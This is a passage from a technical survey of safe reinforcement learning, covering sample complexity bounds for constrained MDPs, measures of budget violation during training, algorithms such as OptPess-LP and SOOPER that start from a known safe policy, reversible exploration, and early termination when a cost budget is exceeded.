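Liu and colleagues' algorithm repeats the same steps in every episode:

1. It counts how often each action, in each state and at each step, has led to each next state. Whenever the number of tries for some combination has doubled, it estimates the probabilities afresh from the tries since the last update.
2. It makes its reward and cost estimates optimistic, with larger bonuses where what follows is very variable.
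3. Within this estimated model, it runs many rounds of the Lagrangian method, which take computing time but no experience. The target is $b+\varepsilon/2$ for the relaxed standard and $b-\Delta$ for the strict one.
4. It follows a mixture of the resulting policies for one episode and records what happens.

At the end, it returns a mixture of the policies from all the episodes.

The proof depends on updating this rarely. The agent chooses its policy using its estimates, so it tends to favour policies that estimation errors make look better than they are. Earlier analyses of constrained learning accounted for this crudely and ended up with extra factors of $S$ and $H$. Rare updates keep the number of possible patterns of visit counts small enough for the proof to cover every one. The algorithm also rounds the price to a grid to limit the number of prices the proof must cover.

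The algorithm needs $\zeta$ as an input, but an operator may not know it. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of 2 in their own setting, using about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ extra samples.

Both guarantees hold with high probability and cover only the policy returned at the end, not the episodes used for learning. Even under the strict standard, the returned mixture includes policies from early in training. Some of these may exceed the budget, offset by later policies with targets below it. An operator who draws one policy from the mixture and uses it permanently could get one that exceeds the budget.

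### Is the strict bound the best possible?

Vaswani and colleagues proved a lower bound of $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for discounted tasks with a simulator, and gave an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors. The extra factor therefore comes from strict feasibility itself, and no algorithm can remove it. Liu and colleagues extend the result to episodic tasks by treating the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, as $H$. They add that a simulator can generate whole episodes, so an agent that learns from episodes can't beat the best method that has a simulator.

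The translation needs two adjustments because Vaswani and colleagues count single steps and assume fixed dynamics, while Liu and colleagues count episodes and let the dynamics change. Counting episodes should remove one power of $H$, and changing dynamics should add one back, which leaves $H^5$. The same adjustments turn the discounted bound without a budget, $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, into $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, which Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved directly. This makes $H^5$ plausible, but a direct proof for episodes would be stronger evidence.

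### What happens when episodes get twice as long

How much the bounds grow when $H$ doubles depends on what happens to $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$:

| When $H$ doubles | Relaxed bound | Strict bound |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ stay the same | × 8 | × 32 |
| $\zeta$ doubles, $\varepsilon$ stays the same | × 8 | × 8 |
| $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ both double | × 2 | × 2 |

If episodes become twice as long and the fast-and-slow robot's budget stays at 5 collisions per episode, $\zeta$ stays at 5 and the strict bound on the number of episodes grows by a factor of 32. If the operator raises the budget to 10 to keep the same collision rate, $\zeta$ doubles and the factor is 8. If the operator also accepts the same error per step instead of per episode, the factor is 2. Each factor is twice as large when counted in steps, because each episode has twice as many steps.

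Doubling the episode length can also increase the strict bound by more than a factor of 32. Suppose the robot averages 0.02 collisions per step even when it goes slowly, and the budget stays at 5. Over 100 steps it averages at least 2 collisions, so $\zeta=3$. Over 200 steps it averages at least 4, so $\zeta=1$, and the strict bound grows by a factor of $32\times9=288$. At 250 steps there is no slack left, so the strict bound is infinite.

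These factors all describe the hardest tasks, and a given task may behave quite differently. The original robot has one state and a fixed risk, so the only thing it has to learn about safety is how often a fast step leads to a collision. Giving up one collision lowers its reward by 6 points at any episode length, so its margin doesn't have to shrink as episodes get longer. It also gets about 50 fast steps of evidence per episode at either length. For this robot, doubling the episode length need not increase the number of episodes needed.

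When both $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ grow with $H$, the remaining factor of 2 comes from dynamics that can change at every step. Researchers have removed it for tasks with fixed dynamics and no budget, but no horizon-free bound for constrained problems appears to have been published. The existing proofs don't carry over easily. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues need rewards that are never negative, while the Lagrangian method works with $r-\lambda c$, which can be negative. Liu and colleagues note that proofs for ordinary tasks often rely on the best policy also being the best from every later step onwards, which is no longer true with a budget.

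### Tasks without episodes, and several budgets

If a task never ends, something other than episode length has to determine how much experience the agent needs. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, studied limits on long-run average cost for an agent with a simulator. They use two quantities. One, $B$, bounds the average time before the agent settles into the states it will keep returning to. The other, which we can call $W$, bounds how much difference the starting state can make to total reward or cost, beyond any difference in the long-run averages. The relaxed and strict bounds are about

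$$\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

simulated steps, with $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ now measured per step. A task that runs for years is no harder to learn than one that runs for a day, provided the effects of a bad start wear off equally fast.

The strict standard again requires more samples, by a factor of $1/\zeta^2$. This agrees with the episodic result, where the factor is $H^2/\zeta^2$, because slack per step is slack per episode divided by $H$. Wei and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for methods that sample every state and action equally often. Their upper bounds hold only under an extra condition on how much the discounted rewards and costs vary. Yu and colleagues study the case without a simulator, where the agent has to learn from one unbroken run.

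The bounds grow with the number of budgets. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends Vaswani and colleagues' method to $d$ budgets. Its relaxed bound grows in proportion to $d$ and its strict bound in proportion to $d^3$. For a robot with separate limits on collisions, energy and noise, the bounds are therefore 3 and 27 times as large as with one limit and the same slack, though the number of samples actually needed may be lower. For the relaxed standard, Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues whose bound grows only with $\log d$, but with $S^2$ instead of $S$, so it is smaller when there are many budgets and few states.

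## Can an agent stay within its budget while it learns?

Sample complexity bounds don't count overspending during training, which matters if the agent learns on real equipment. How well an algorithm can limit this overspending depends mainly on what the agent knows at the start. An agent that already has one policy safely under budget can keep the expected cost of every episode within the budget and still approach the best policy. Without such a policy, no algorithm can rule out overspending, but some can limit the total.

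### Signed and positive violation

Suppose the fast-and-slow robot has 100 steps per episode and a budget of 5 collisions on average. In odd episodes it takes 90 fast steps, with 9 expected collisions, and in even episodes it takes 10, with 1 expected collision. If it follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its total violation over $K$ episodes, with and without letting cheap episodes offset expensive ones, is

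$$\text{signed}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(C(\pi_k)-b\big),\qquad \text{positive}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;C(\pi_k)-b\big).$$

The signed violation is $4-4=0$ for every pair of episodes. The positive violation is 4 per pair, or 2,000 over 1,000 episodes.

Regret can cancel out in the same way. The policy with 90 fast steps earns 94, 24 more than the best policy within the budget, and the policy with 10 fast steps earns 46, 24 less. Both signed measures therefore average zero, as they would if the robot had already learned the best policy within the budget, even though every second episode has almost twice the permitted number of collisions.

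Efroni and colleagues proved bounds on both measures. Their OptCMDP algorithm keeps a set of all the environments that fit its data. Before each episode, it finds the environment in this set and the policy that together promise the most reward within the budget, and follows that policy. It does this with an enlarged version of the linear program for CMDPs. A variant, OptCMDP-bonus, replaces the set with bonuses on the estimated rewards and costs, which makes the linear program smaller. For both algorithms, the positive violation and the positive regret are at most about

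$$H^2\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms.

If total violation grows with $\sqrt K$, 100 times as many episodes bring at most 10 times as much violation, so the average per episode falls to a tenth. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a bound on positive violation also limits the number of bad episodes. Suppose the total is at most $10\sqrt K$. After 10,000 episodes it is at most 1,000, so the agent can have followed a policy at least 1 unit over budget in no more than 1,000 episodes, or 10 per cent. After a million episodes, the limit is 1 per cent, whereas a bound on signed violation would not limit the number of such episodes.

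### Stopping the oscillation in Lagrangian methods

Efroni and colleagues also analysed two Lagrangian algorithms, which run faster because they don't solve a constrained problem before each episode. They could bound only the signed measures for these algorithms, and left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better. The difficulty is that the algorithms can oscillate, as the can-collecting robot does between searching all shift and waiting all shift.

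Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, solved the problem by adding two terms to the game between the policy and the price:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \ R(\pi)-\lambda\big(C(\pi)-b\big)+\tau\Big(\text{entropy}(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

Entropy measures how random the policy is. Rewarding it makes the policy change gradually with $\lambda$ instead of jumping between extremes. The $\lambda^2$ term discourages very large values of $\lambda$. With both terms, the game has a single solution and the oscillations die down. That solution differs slightly from the best policy for the original problem, so the algorithm uses a smaller $\tau$ when it has more episodes.

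In simulations of a small random environment with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, the ordinary Lagrangian method kept exceeding the budget throughout, while the new method settled down. Changing the learning rate affected the speed of the ordinary method's oscillations but not their size. The researchers designed the environment so that reward conflicted with the constraint, because otherwise the oscillations would not occur. They also chose the settings by experiment, since those in the proof would have needed many episodes to show a benefit.

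The proved rate is slow. Positive violation and regret grow as $K^{0.93}$ over $K$ episodes, so halving the average violation could take more than 16,000 times as many episodes. If they grew as $\sqrt K$, it would take 4 times as many. Müller and colleagues' 2023 algorithm had already achieved $\sqrt K$ with a different Lagrangian method, but it needed more computation and a known safe policy for an initial training phase.

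Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reached $\sqrt K$ without either. After each episode, their algorithm sets the penalty to zero if it estimates that the policy is within the budget, and otherwise to $(H+1)/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the Slater constant. For the fast-and-slow robot, the higher penalty is $101/5=20.2$ points per collision. The policy with 9 expected collisions then scores $94-4\times20.2=13.2$, and the policy with 1 scores 46. Both are below 70, the best reward within the budget. The penalty is high enough that no policy can score more than 70, so the shortfalls from 70 are never negative and can't cancel out. A learning method designed for rewards that change from episode to episode keeps the total shortfall to the order of $\sqrt K$. The algorithm requires the value of $\zeta$ in advance.

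An agent can reduce violation further by accepting more regret. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), the agent aims below its budget by a margin that shrinks roughly as $K^{-1/6}$. Once $K$ is large enough, its positive violation grows only with logarithms of $K$. Its regret grows as $K^{5/6}$, so halving the average regret could take 64 times as many episodes.

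### Starting from a known safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, removed the violation altogether for an agent that starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$ and knows its expected cost, $c_0$, which must be below the budget. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. In each episode it does the following:

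1. It estimates the transitions, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. It adds a bonus to each estimated reward and a safety margin to each estimated cost. Both are larger for actions it has rarely tried.
3. It calculates the pessimistic cost of $\pi_0$. If this is at least $(b+c_0)/2$, halfway between the policy's true cost and the budget, it follows $\pi_0$ for the episode.
4. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most $b$, and uses a linear program to find the one with the highest optimistic reward. It follows that policy for the episode.

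The agent therefore follows either $\pi_0$, which is safe by assumption, or a policy whose pessimistic cost fits the budget. That policy is safe too, since its true cost is almost certainly below the pessimistic estimate. The third step ensures that at least one policy, $\pi_0$, passes the test in the fourth step, and that the agent has room to try other policies.

A simplified version for the fast-and-slow robot shows how the set of permitted policies grows. Suppose the robot knows that slow steps are harmless and at first treats every fast step as a certain collision. With a budget of 5, it can take five fast steps in its first episode. After 100 fast steps with 10 collisions, it can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below about 16 per cent, which allows 30 fast steps per episode. After 10,000 fast steps with 1,000 collisions, this upper bound on the risk is about 10.5 per cent,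 which allows 47. The number of fast steps allowed approaches 50, the most the budget permits, without exceeding it.

OptPess-LP needs much wider margins than this, because they must hold for every state, action and step throughout training. The margin on each cost is

$$(1+HS)\sqrt{\frac{\log(16S^2AHK/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that step, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 10 million planned episodes and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about $555/\sqrt N$. The pessimistic cost of $\pi_0$ includes ten such margins, one for each step. If the slack $b-c_0$ is 5, they have to add up to less than 2.5, which takes about 4.9 million episodes even if $\pi_0$ does exactly the same thing every time. Until then, the agent tries nothing new. Efroni and colleagues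 made a similar criticism of earlier methods with guarantees of this kind, which they considered too conservative to perform well in practice.

### Why thin slack slows learning

With high probability, the regret of OptPess-LP is at most about

$$\frac{H^3}{b-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

plus a term that doesn't grow with $K$ except through logarithms. This is OptCMDP's bound multiplied by $H/(b-c_0)$, which is what the agent pays for staying within the budget in every episode.

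The factor comes from the safety margins, as in the strict bound on sample complexity. If uncertainty makes the best policy look $e$ units over budget, the agent has to follow $\pi_0$ often enough to save $e$ units on average, which can reduce its reward by up to $He/(b-c_0)$ per episode. When the slack $b-c_0$ is small, the agent has to follow $\pi_0$ much more often.

For a robot with 100-step episodes, the factor is 20 with a slack of 5 and 1,000 with a slack of 0.1. Since average regret falls as $1/\sqrt K$, reaching the same average as OptCMDP could take 400 times as many episodes with a slack of 5 and a million times as many with a slack of 0.1. Doubling the episode length at the same slack multiplies the regret bound by 8 and the number of episodes needed for a given average regret by 64.

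The relevant slack is that of the policy the agent knows at the start. If the robot's known policy takes 48 fast steps, its slack is only 0.2, even though going slowly throughout would give a slack of 5. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves a lower bound showing that not knowing a policy with more slack at the start increases regret, even when such a policy exists. Its algorithm learns a policy with slack comparable to the largest possible while staying within the budget in every episode.

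Later algorithms improved the other factors. Bura and colleagues (2022) removed a factor of $\sqrt S$, and Yu and others (2025) also reduced $H^3$ to $H^{2.5}$. All of their bounds still divide by the slack. According to *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), nobody knows whether this division is necessary in the $\sqrt K$ term.

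It is not necessary for one special kind of limit. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, study an agent that may never earn much less than an existing policy, such as the one a company already uses. Their StepMix algorithm blends the existing policy with an optimistic one, and uses more of the optimistic policy as its pessimistic reward estimate improves. The regret is about

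$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}+\frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the permitted loss of reward per episode and $\Delta_0$ is how far the existing policy falls short of the best one. The first term is the same as without a limit, and the second doesn't grow with $K$. A likely reason is that a policy moves away from this kind of limit as it improves. With a cost budget, the best policy often uses the whole budget, so the agent needs a safety margin throughout training.

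### Learning without a known safe policy

A simple example shows why some prior knowledge is necessary. A machine has two buttons, one harmless and one with a cost of 10, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It presses one button per episode, and its budget is an expected cost of 4 per episode. Whatever policy it starts with, it presses one of the buttons with probability at least 1/2. If that is the costly button, the expected cost is at least 5, which exceeds the budget. A safe policy exists in either case, with a slack of 4, but the agent can't be sure of following one from the first episode.

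Liu, Zhou and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for an agent that knows some policy has an expected cost of $c_0$ but not which one. It uses a Lagrangian method with optimistic cost estimates and a reduced budget, $b-\epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$. At first $\epsilon_k$ may be so large that no policy fits the reduced budget, but then the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising and pushes the agent towards lower-cost policies. The total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, and the regret bound has the same leading term as OptPess-LP's.

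This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it covers only signed violation, which lets episodes under budget offset episodes over budget. An agent that alternated between 9 and 1 expected collisions would satisfy it. Over $K$ episodes, the reductions add up to the order of $\sqrt K$, which offsets violations of the same order caused by estimation errors. The bound's constant also includes a term of about $H^5S^3A/(b-c_0)^2$, which is 400 million units for 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a slack of 1. A ten-step episode can't go more than 10 units over budget, so the bound is useless for the first 40 million episodes.

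Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that balances several goals, such as speed and energy use. Its safety guarantee depends on what it knows at the start. If it knows a safe policy and that policy's cost, it can stay within budget in every episode. If it knows only the policy, it can follow it to estimate the cost cautiously, still without going over budget. If it knows neither, it has to find a safe policy first, and its total budget violation is at most a constant.

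A safe policy doesn't have to be good at the task. Müller and colleagues (2023) give the example of a racing car that stays on the track by driving very slowly. Li, Huang and colleagues show that an agent can work out an initial policy from recordings of a safe system, if there are enough.

### Larger problems

OptPess-LP solves a linear program before each episode, which is impractical when there are very many states. Kitamura and colleagues extended the zero-violation guarantee to environments whose transition probabilities are linear in $d$ features. Their algorithm gives the policy a weight on cost, and a larger weight makes the policy more cautious. It searches for the smallest weight at which the pessimistic cost fits the budget, halving the search range at each try. If even the largest weight fails, it follows the known safe policy for that episode.

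The number of episodes in which this happens grows only with the logarithm of $K$, so it roughly doubles between 1,000 episodes and a million. The computing time doesn't depend on the number of states, whereas an earlier method with weaker guarantees took time that grew as $K^H$. The bounds are still loose. The regret bound grows as $H^4$, and the limit on uses of the safe policy is proportional to $d^3H^4$ divided by the square of the slack. With 10 features, 10 steps and a slack of 1, this expression equals 10 million, before multiplying by the logarithm.

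An agent may also have to explore before anyone has decided what its task is. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, let an agent explore safely without a reward and then plan for any reward it is later given. Their SWEET algorithm chooses the policy with the most uncertain outcome among those that look safe under pessimistic cost estimates. It also takes occasional random actions and sets aside part of the budget to cover them. Exploration stops once no safe-looking policy has a very uncertain outcome.

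The agent can then plan for a new reward and even for a new budget. Up to constant factors, it needs as many episodes as the best methods without a safety limit. This is consistent with the slow learning of OptPess-LP, because an agent that explores without a reward has no regret to minimise and can follow a cautious policy most of the time without doing worse by the theory's measure.

### Policy priors and feasible zones

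For real robots, the safe policy usually comes from a simulator or from recorded data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call it a policy prior. Their SOOPER algorithm lets the learning policy act as long as the prior could still take over and finish within the budget. Before each action, it checks that

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i+\gamma^t\,\hat Q(s_t,a_t)<b,$$

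where the sum is the discounted cost so far, and $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior. If the check fails, the prior chooses the action instead. As the agent's model of the environment improves, the estimate becomes less pessimistic and the prior takes over less often.

Wendl and colleagues prove that expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and that average regret falls towards zero. They assume that the environment responds smoothly to the agent's actions, that random disturbances follow a bell curve, that the agent's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and that the prior is cautious in every state.

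The check adds up costs as they occur. That approach led the fast-and-slow robot to average one collision, when its budget was half a collision. The theorem for SOOPER accounts for chance, so either its assumptions rule out cases like this one or the guarantee is weaker than stated.

SOOPER stayed within its limits in simulation and on a small remote-controlled racing car. The car had to reach a point behind three tyres without hitting them, and a controller adjusted its movements 60 times a second. SOOPER started with a prior policy from a simple simulator. By the end of training, its reward was about twice the prior policy's, and its average cost had stayed within the limit throughout. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The practical version uses the disagreement between several neural networks to estimate uncertainty, so the proof applies only if that estimate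 is reliable.

Some tasks need a limit on every state rather than on a total. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) represent what the agent knows as an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. The feasible zone contains the actions that are safe whichever of these next states occurs, and that always lead to a state with another such action. The agent explores inside the zone and uses the data to rule out possible next states, which enlarges the zone. It repeats this until neither the zone nor the model changes.

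The zone can grow only if the agent can use data from inside it to predict the results of actions outside it. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that similar actions in similar states have similar results. For example, if a car stops within 6 metres at 20 km/h, and each extra km/h adds at most 1 metre to its stopping distance, it can stop within 9 metres at 23 km/h. With 9 metres of clear road, the car can safely try that speed and measure its actual stopping distance.

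The zone may stop growing before it includes every safe action, because some actions may be too different from anything the agent can try. On classic control tasks, the algorithm stopped after a few rounds and never broke the limit. The method assumes that the environment has no randomness and that the initial set of possibilities includes the truth. Finding the best model is NP-hard, so the practical version uses an approximation.

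### Reversible exploration

A budget covers only the harm that the designer has assigned a cost to. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) instead require the agent to be able to return to a home state. They give the examples of a beginner who flies a model helicopter low enough to land it safely by switching it off, and a skier who avoids a valley with no lift. They define exploration as safe if an agent recalled at a random time can get back to its home state with at least a chosen probability. The learned reset policy of Eysenbach and colleagues applies the same idea, but the agent has to reach irreversible states to discover them.

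Moldovan and Abbeel's agent starts with beliefs about how the environment might work, and it needs one return plan that is likely to succeed across all the possibilities. Suppose the way back from a certain place is either up or left, with equal probability, and a wrong choice is fatal. A way back certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which one it is, so any return plan has only a 50 per cent chance of working. Planning with the average of the two possibilities can make an unsafe journey look safe.

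Deciding whether any policy meets this condition is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check, in which the agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its estimated chance of returning. The stricter condition can rule out some safe routes. The agent first finds the best policy for returning, then solves a constrained MDP to find the exploration policy with the largest bonus that keeps the chance of return high enough. In their experiments, which used grids of up to 50 by 100 squares and included exploring Martian terrain, the method still explored better than methods that ignored safety.

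The required probability applies to each recall, so the risk adds up over training. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of returning from each trip and the trips are independent, it has a 12 per cent chance of returning from 20 trips in a row.

The definition also rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A skier whose hotel is in the valley should ski down even if there is no lift, and a robot that cuts wood or delivers parcels can't undo its work. The definition treats these successes like crashes. A designer could count successful endings as home states too, but would then have to know in advance which endings are good. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead suggests letting the agent ask a person for help when it reaches a state it can't leave. This makes more of the environment accessible, but someone must be available and able to help.

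A cost budget doesn't have this problem, because the designer can assign zero cost to a harmless irreversible action. But a budget may allow the agent to fall into a pit where it does no damage and learns nothing. That matters less in the episodic theory, which assumes every episode starts afresh at no cost.

### What zero violation allows

The guarantees above apply to expected cost, except for Yang and colleagues' limit on every state and Moldovan and Abbeel's condition. "Zero violation" means that, with high probability, every policy the agent follows has an expected cost within the budget. If the fast-and-slow robot takes 50 fast steps in every episode, it has no violation in this sense, even though about 38% of its episodes have more than 5 collisions.

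A limit on expected cost can also allow rare but severe accidents. If a reckless policy has a cost of 100 per episode and the safe policy has none, the agent can follow the reckless one in an average of one out of 20 episodes and still meet a budget of 5. More generally, if the safe policy's expected cost is below the budget, the agent can occasionally try any other policy, so these algorithms limit how often the agent may do something dangerous but don't forbid it.

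The high-probability condition matters less, because the probability covers the whole of training and can be raised without making the safety margins much wider. In the OptPess-LP example with 10 states, reducing the probability of failure from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent widens them by only about 6 per cent.

One way to make individual episodes less likely to exceed the limit is to lower the average budget. If the robot took 27 fast steps instead of 50, it would have more than 5 collisions in at most 5 per cent of episodes. This corresponds to an average budget of 2.7 collisions and lowers the robot's reward from 70 to 56.2.

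The robot could do better if the designer added its collision count to the state and assigned a cost of 1 only when the count passes 5. The expected cost would then be the probability of going over the limit, and a budget of 0.05 would keep that probability to 5 per cent. OptPess-LP could apply this budget during training, but its guarantee would be far weaker. The count has seven possible values, from 0 to 5 and "over", so there would be seven times as many states. The slack of the safe policy would fall from 5 to 0.05. Together, these changes would multiply the leading term of the regret bound by about $7^{1.5}\times100\approx1{,}850$. A specialised algorithm could probably reduce this factor, since the rule for updating the count is already known, but it would still have to learn about a rare event with very little slack.

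## What happens when exceeding the budget ends the episode?

A designer can let an agent explore freely and end the episode as soon as its cost exceeds the budget, instead of restricting the agent to cautious policies. If the fast-and-slow robot has a budget of 5 collisions and stops at the sixth, no episode can have more than 6. This limit holds from the first episode of training, and the robot doesn't need to know a safe policy.

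Stopping early can also help exploration. In the corridor with a pit behind the start, an agent moving at random had a 4.7 per cent chance of finding the goal in one episode of 400 steps. If a fall ends the episode and a new one starts immediately, the chance of finding the goal within 400 steps in total rises to 61 per cent, nearly as high as with a wall instead of a pit. But the agent then falls about 20 times in those 400 steps instead of at most once. The better exploration is worth the extra falls in a simulator, but not if every fall breaks something.

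### The early-terminated decision process

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one by ending episodes early. It adds the accumulated cost to the state and changes nothing else while that cost is within the budget. Once the cost exceeds the budget, the agent moves to an end state and receives a low reward $r_e$. Sauté RL also penalises an agent that has used up its budget, but it lets the episode continue.

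The can-collecting robot shows why the end reward has to be low. With a budget of 7 units per shift, it can search at most three times and collects 16 cans. If $r_e$ is 0, it does better by searching a fourth time on the last step, when ending the episode forfeits no later rewards. It then collects 18 cans and uses 8 units. If $r_e$ is below −2, this plan scores less than 16, and the best policy is to search three times.

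Sun and colleagues prove that, with a low enough $r_e$, the best policy for the early-terminated process is also best for the constrained problem. A policy that stays within the budget never reaches the end state and so earns the same in both problems, while one that exceeds the budget receives $r_e$, which can outweigh anything it earned before.

The proof assumes that nothing in the environment is random and that the budget applies to every episode. With an average budget, the two problems have different solutions. For example, early termination would penalise half of the shifts under the coin-tossing policy, which is the best policy for an average budget of 7 units.

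Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how severe the penalty must be. The difficulty is that an agent can be doomed before anything has gone wrong, like a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop. The penalty has to deter the agent from entering such a state, even though the failure comes later and the agent discounts it. They charge a penalty of $C$ at every step from the failure onwards, for ever, and prove that safe actions always have the higher value if

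$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards and $H^*$ is the longest possible delay between entering a doomed state and failing. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps, and 1.73 if it can take 100. These correspond to single end rewards of about −11 and −173. The formula also assumes an environment without randomness.

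In practice, setting the end reward very low can make an agent too cautious. When Sun and colleagues lowered $r_e$, their agents incurred less cost but also earned less reward. The team settled on −10 for mazes and −1 for other tasks. *ROSARL* (2023) estimates the penalty and updates it during training, so it doesn't have to be chosen in advance.

### How much learning does early stopping save?

Suppose an environment has 100 states, 40 of them forbidden. An agent that carries on after a violation may have to learn about all 100. If entering a forbidden state ends the episode, the agent has to learn about only the 60 permitted states and the end state. For environments without randomness, the best possible guarantee on total regret is $2HSA$. The worst case is therefore $200HA$ without early stopping and at most $122HA$ with it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the worst-case advantage is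 at least

$$\frac{100}{100-40+1}=\frac{100}{61}\approx1.6.$$

The result requires that moves are deterministic, that costs arise only from entering forbidden states, and that no forbidden state leads back to a permitted one. If one did, an agent that continued after entering it might discover something useful in the permitted states beyond.

The comparison is also a poor guide to any particular task. The figure of $200HA$ comes from the hardest problem with 100 states, whose budget is so loose that nothing is forbidden. An ordinary algorithm might do much better on the problem with 40 forbidden states. On the other hand, the bound leaves out the steps that early stopping saves. Only one state is forbidden in the corridor with a pit, so the formula gives a ratio of 1, but stopping at each fall made the agent 13 times as likely to find the goal.

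### When stopping keeps the agent near the start

If an untrained agent has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the budget at each step, it survives 50 steps in about one episode out of 200, so it learns almost nothing about the states that come later. Sun and colleagues call this problem limited state visitation. In a square maze bordered with lava, they found that a random agent whose episodes ended at the lava visited a much smaller area around the start than one that could ignore the lava.

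Their remedy is to help the agent apply what it has learned to states it hasn't visited. They add a recurrent network to the TD3 algorithm. This network summarises the last few states, actions and rewards, and passes the summary to the networks that choose actions and estimate values. The idea comes from meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt to new ones. Here, each starting state serves as a separate task.

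They tested the method in mazes 16 units wide. The agent started in the centre and had 32 steps to reach a goal on the right-hand edge without touching lava. The number of successes out of ten was:

| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian method | 3 | 1 |
| Early termination with a recurrent network | 10 | 8 |

An agent in these mazes needs only its current position to choose well, so the researchers attribute the gain to better generalisation rather than memory. In a separate comparison, the recurrent version did much better than ordinary TD3 when every episode started in the centre. This supports their explanation, though ten attempts per maze is a small sample.

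Early stopping can narrow what the agent learns, but this isn't always harmful. On three simulated walking robots, both versions of TD3 learned to walk when a fall ended the episode, and neither did when the episode continued. A fallen robot gathers a lot of experience of lying on the ground, which is of little use for walking.

For tasks with a budget above zero, Sun and colleagues mostly used a stricter rule that ended the episode at the first cost. This worked surprisingly well. On a Safety Gym task with a simulated car and a budget of 50, the strict rule led to lower cost and higher reward than giving the agent its remaining budget and time. In theory, the strict rule can't have a better optimum, so it probably did better because it was easier to learn. It fails completely if the agent has to incur some cost to succeed. For example, if a ring of hazards surrounds the start and the goal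 is outside it, an agent with a budget of 1 can cross the ring once, but under the strict rule the episode ends before it reaches the other side.

### Limiting each episode and limiting the average

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, study early stopping in random environments. An episode ends after $H$ steps or when the total cost exceeds the budget, and the next episode starts with a full budget. They compare this to a game that ends when the player's energy runs out. They call the rule a knapsack constraint and use two small examples to show that it can favour different behaviour from a limit on average cost.

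In the first example, the budget is 0.5 units of a resource and the agent makes one choice. A steady action always uses 0.5 units and leads to a reward of 0.5. A risky action uses either 0 or 1 unit, with equal probability, and leads to a reward of 0.8 if the episode is still running.

| | Steady action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward with a limit on average cost | 0.5 | 0.8 |
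| Expected reward if overspending ends the episode | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both actions meet the average budget, so an algorithm designed for that budget ends up choosing the risky one. When overspending ends the episode, the risky action loses its reward half the time, so the steady one is better.

The second example, like McMahan and Zhu's two-step example, starts with a random cost and shows that the agent needs to know its remaining budget. An agent that checks it earns 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 for one that doesn't. These figures assume the higher first cost is 0.5. The printed value is 1, which would exceed the budget of 0.5 before the agent had made its choice.

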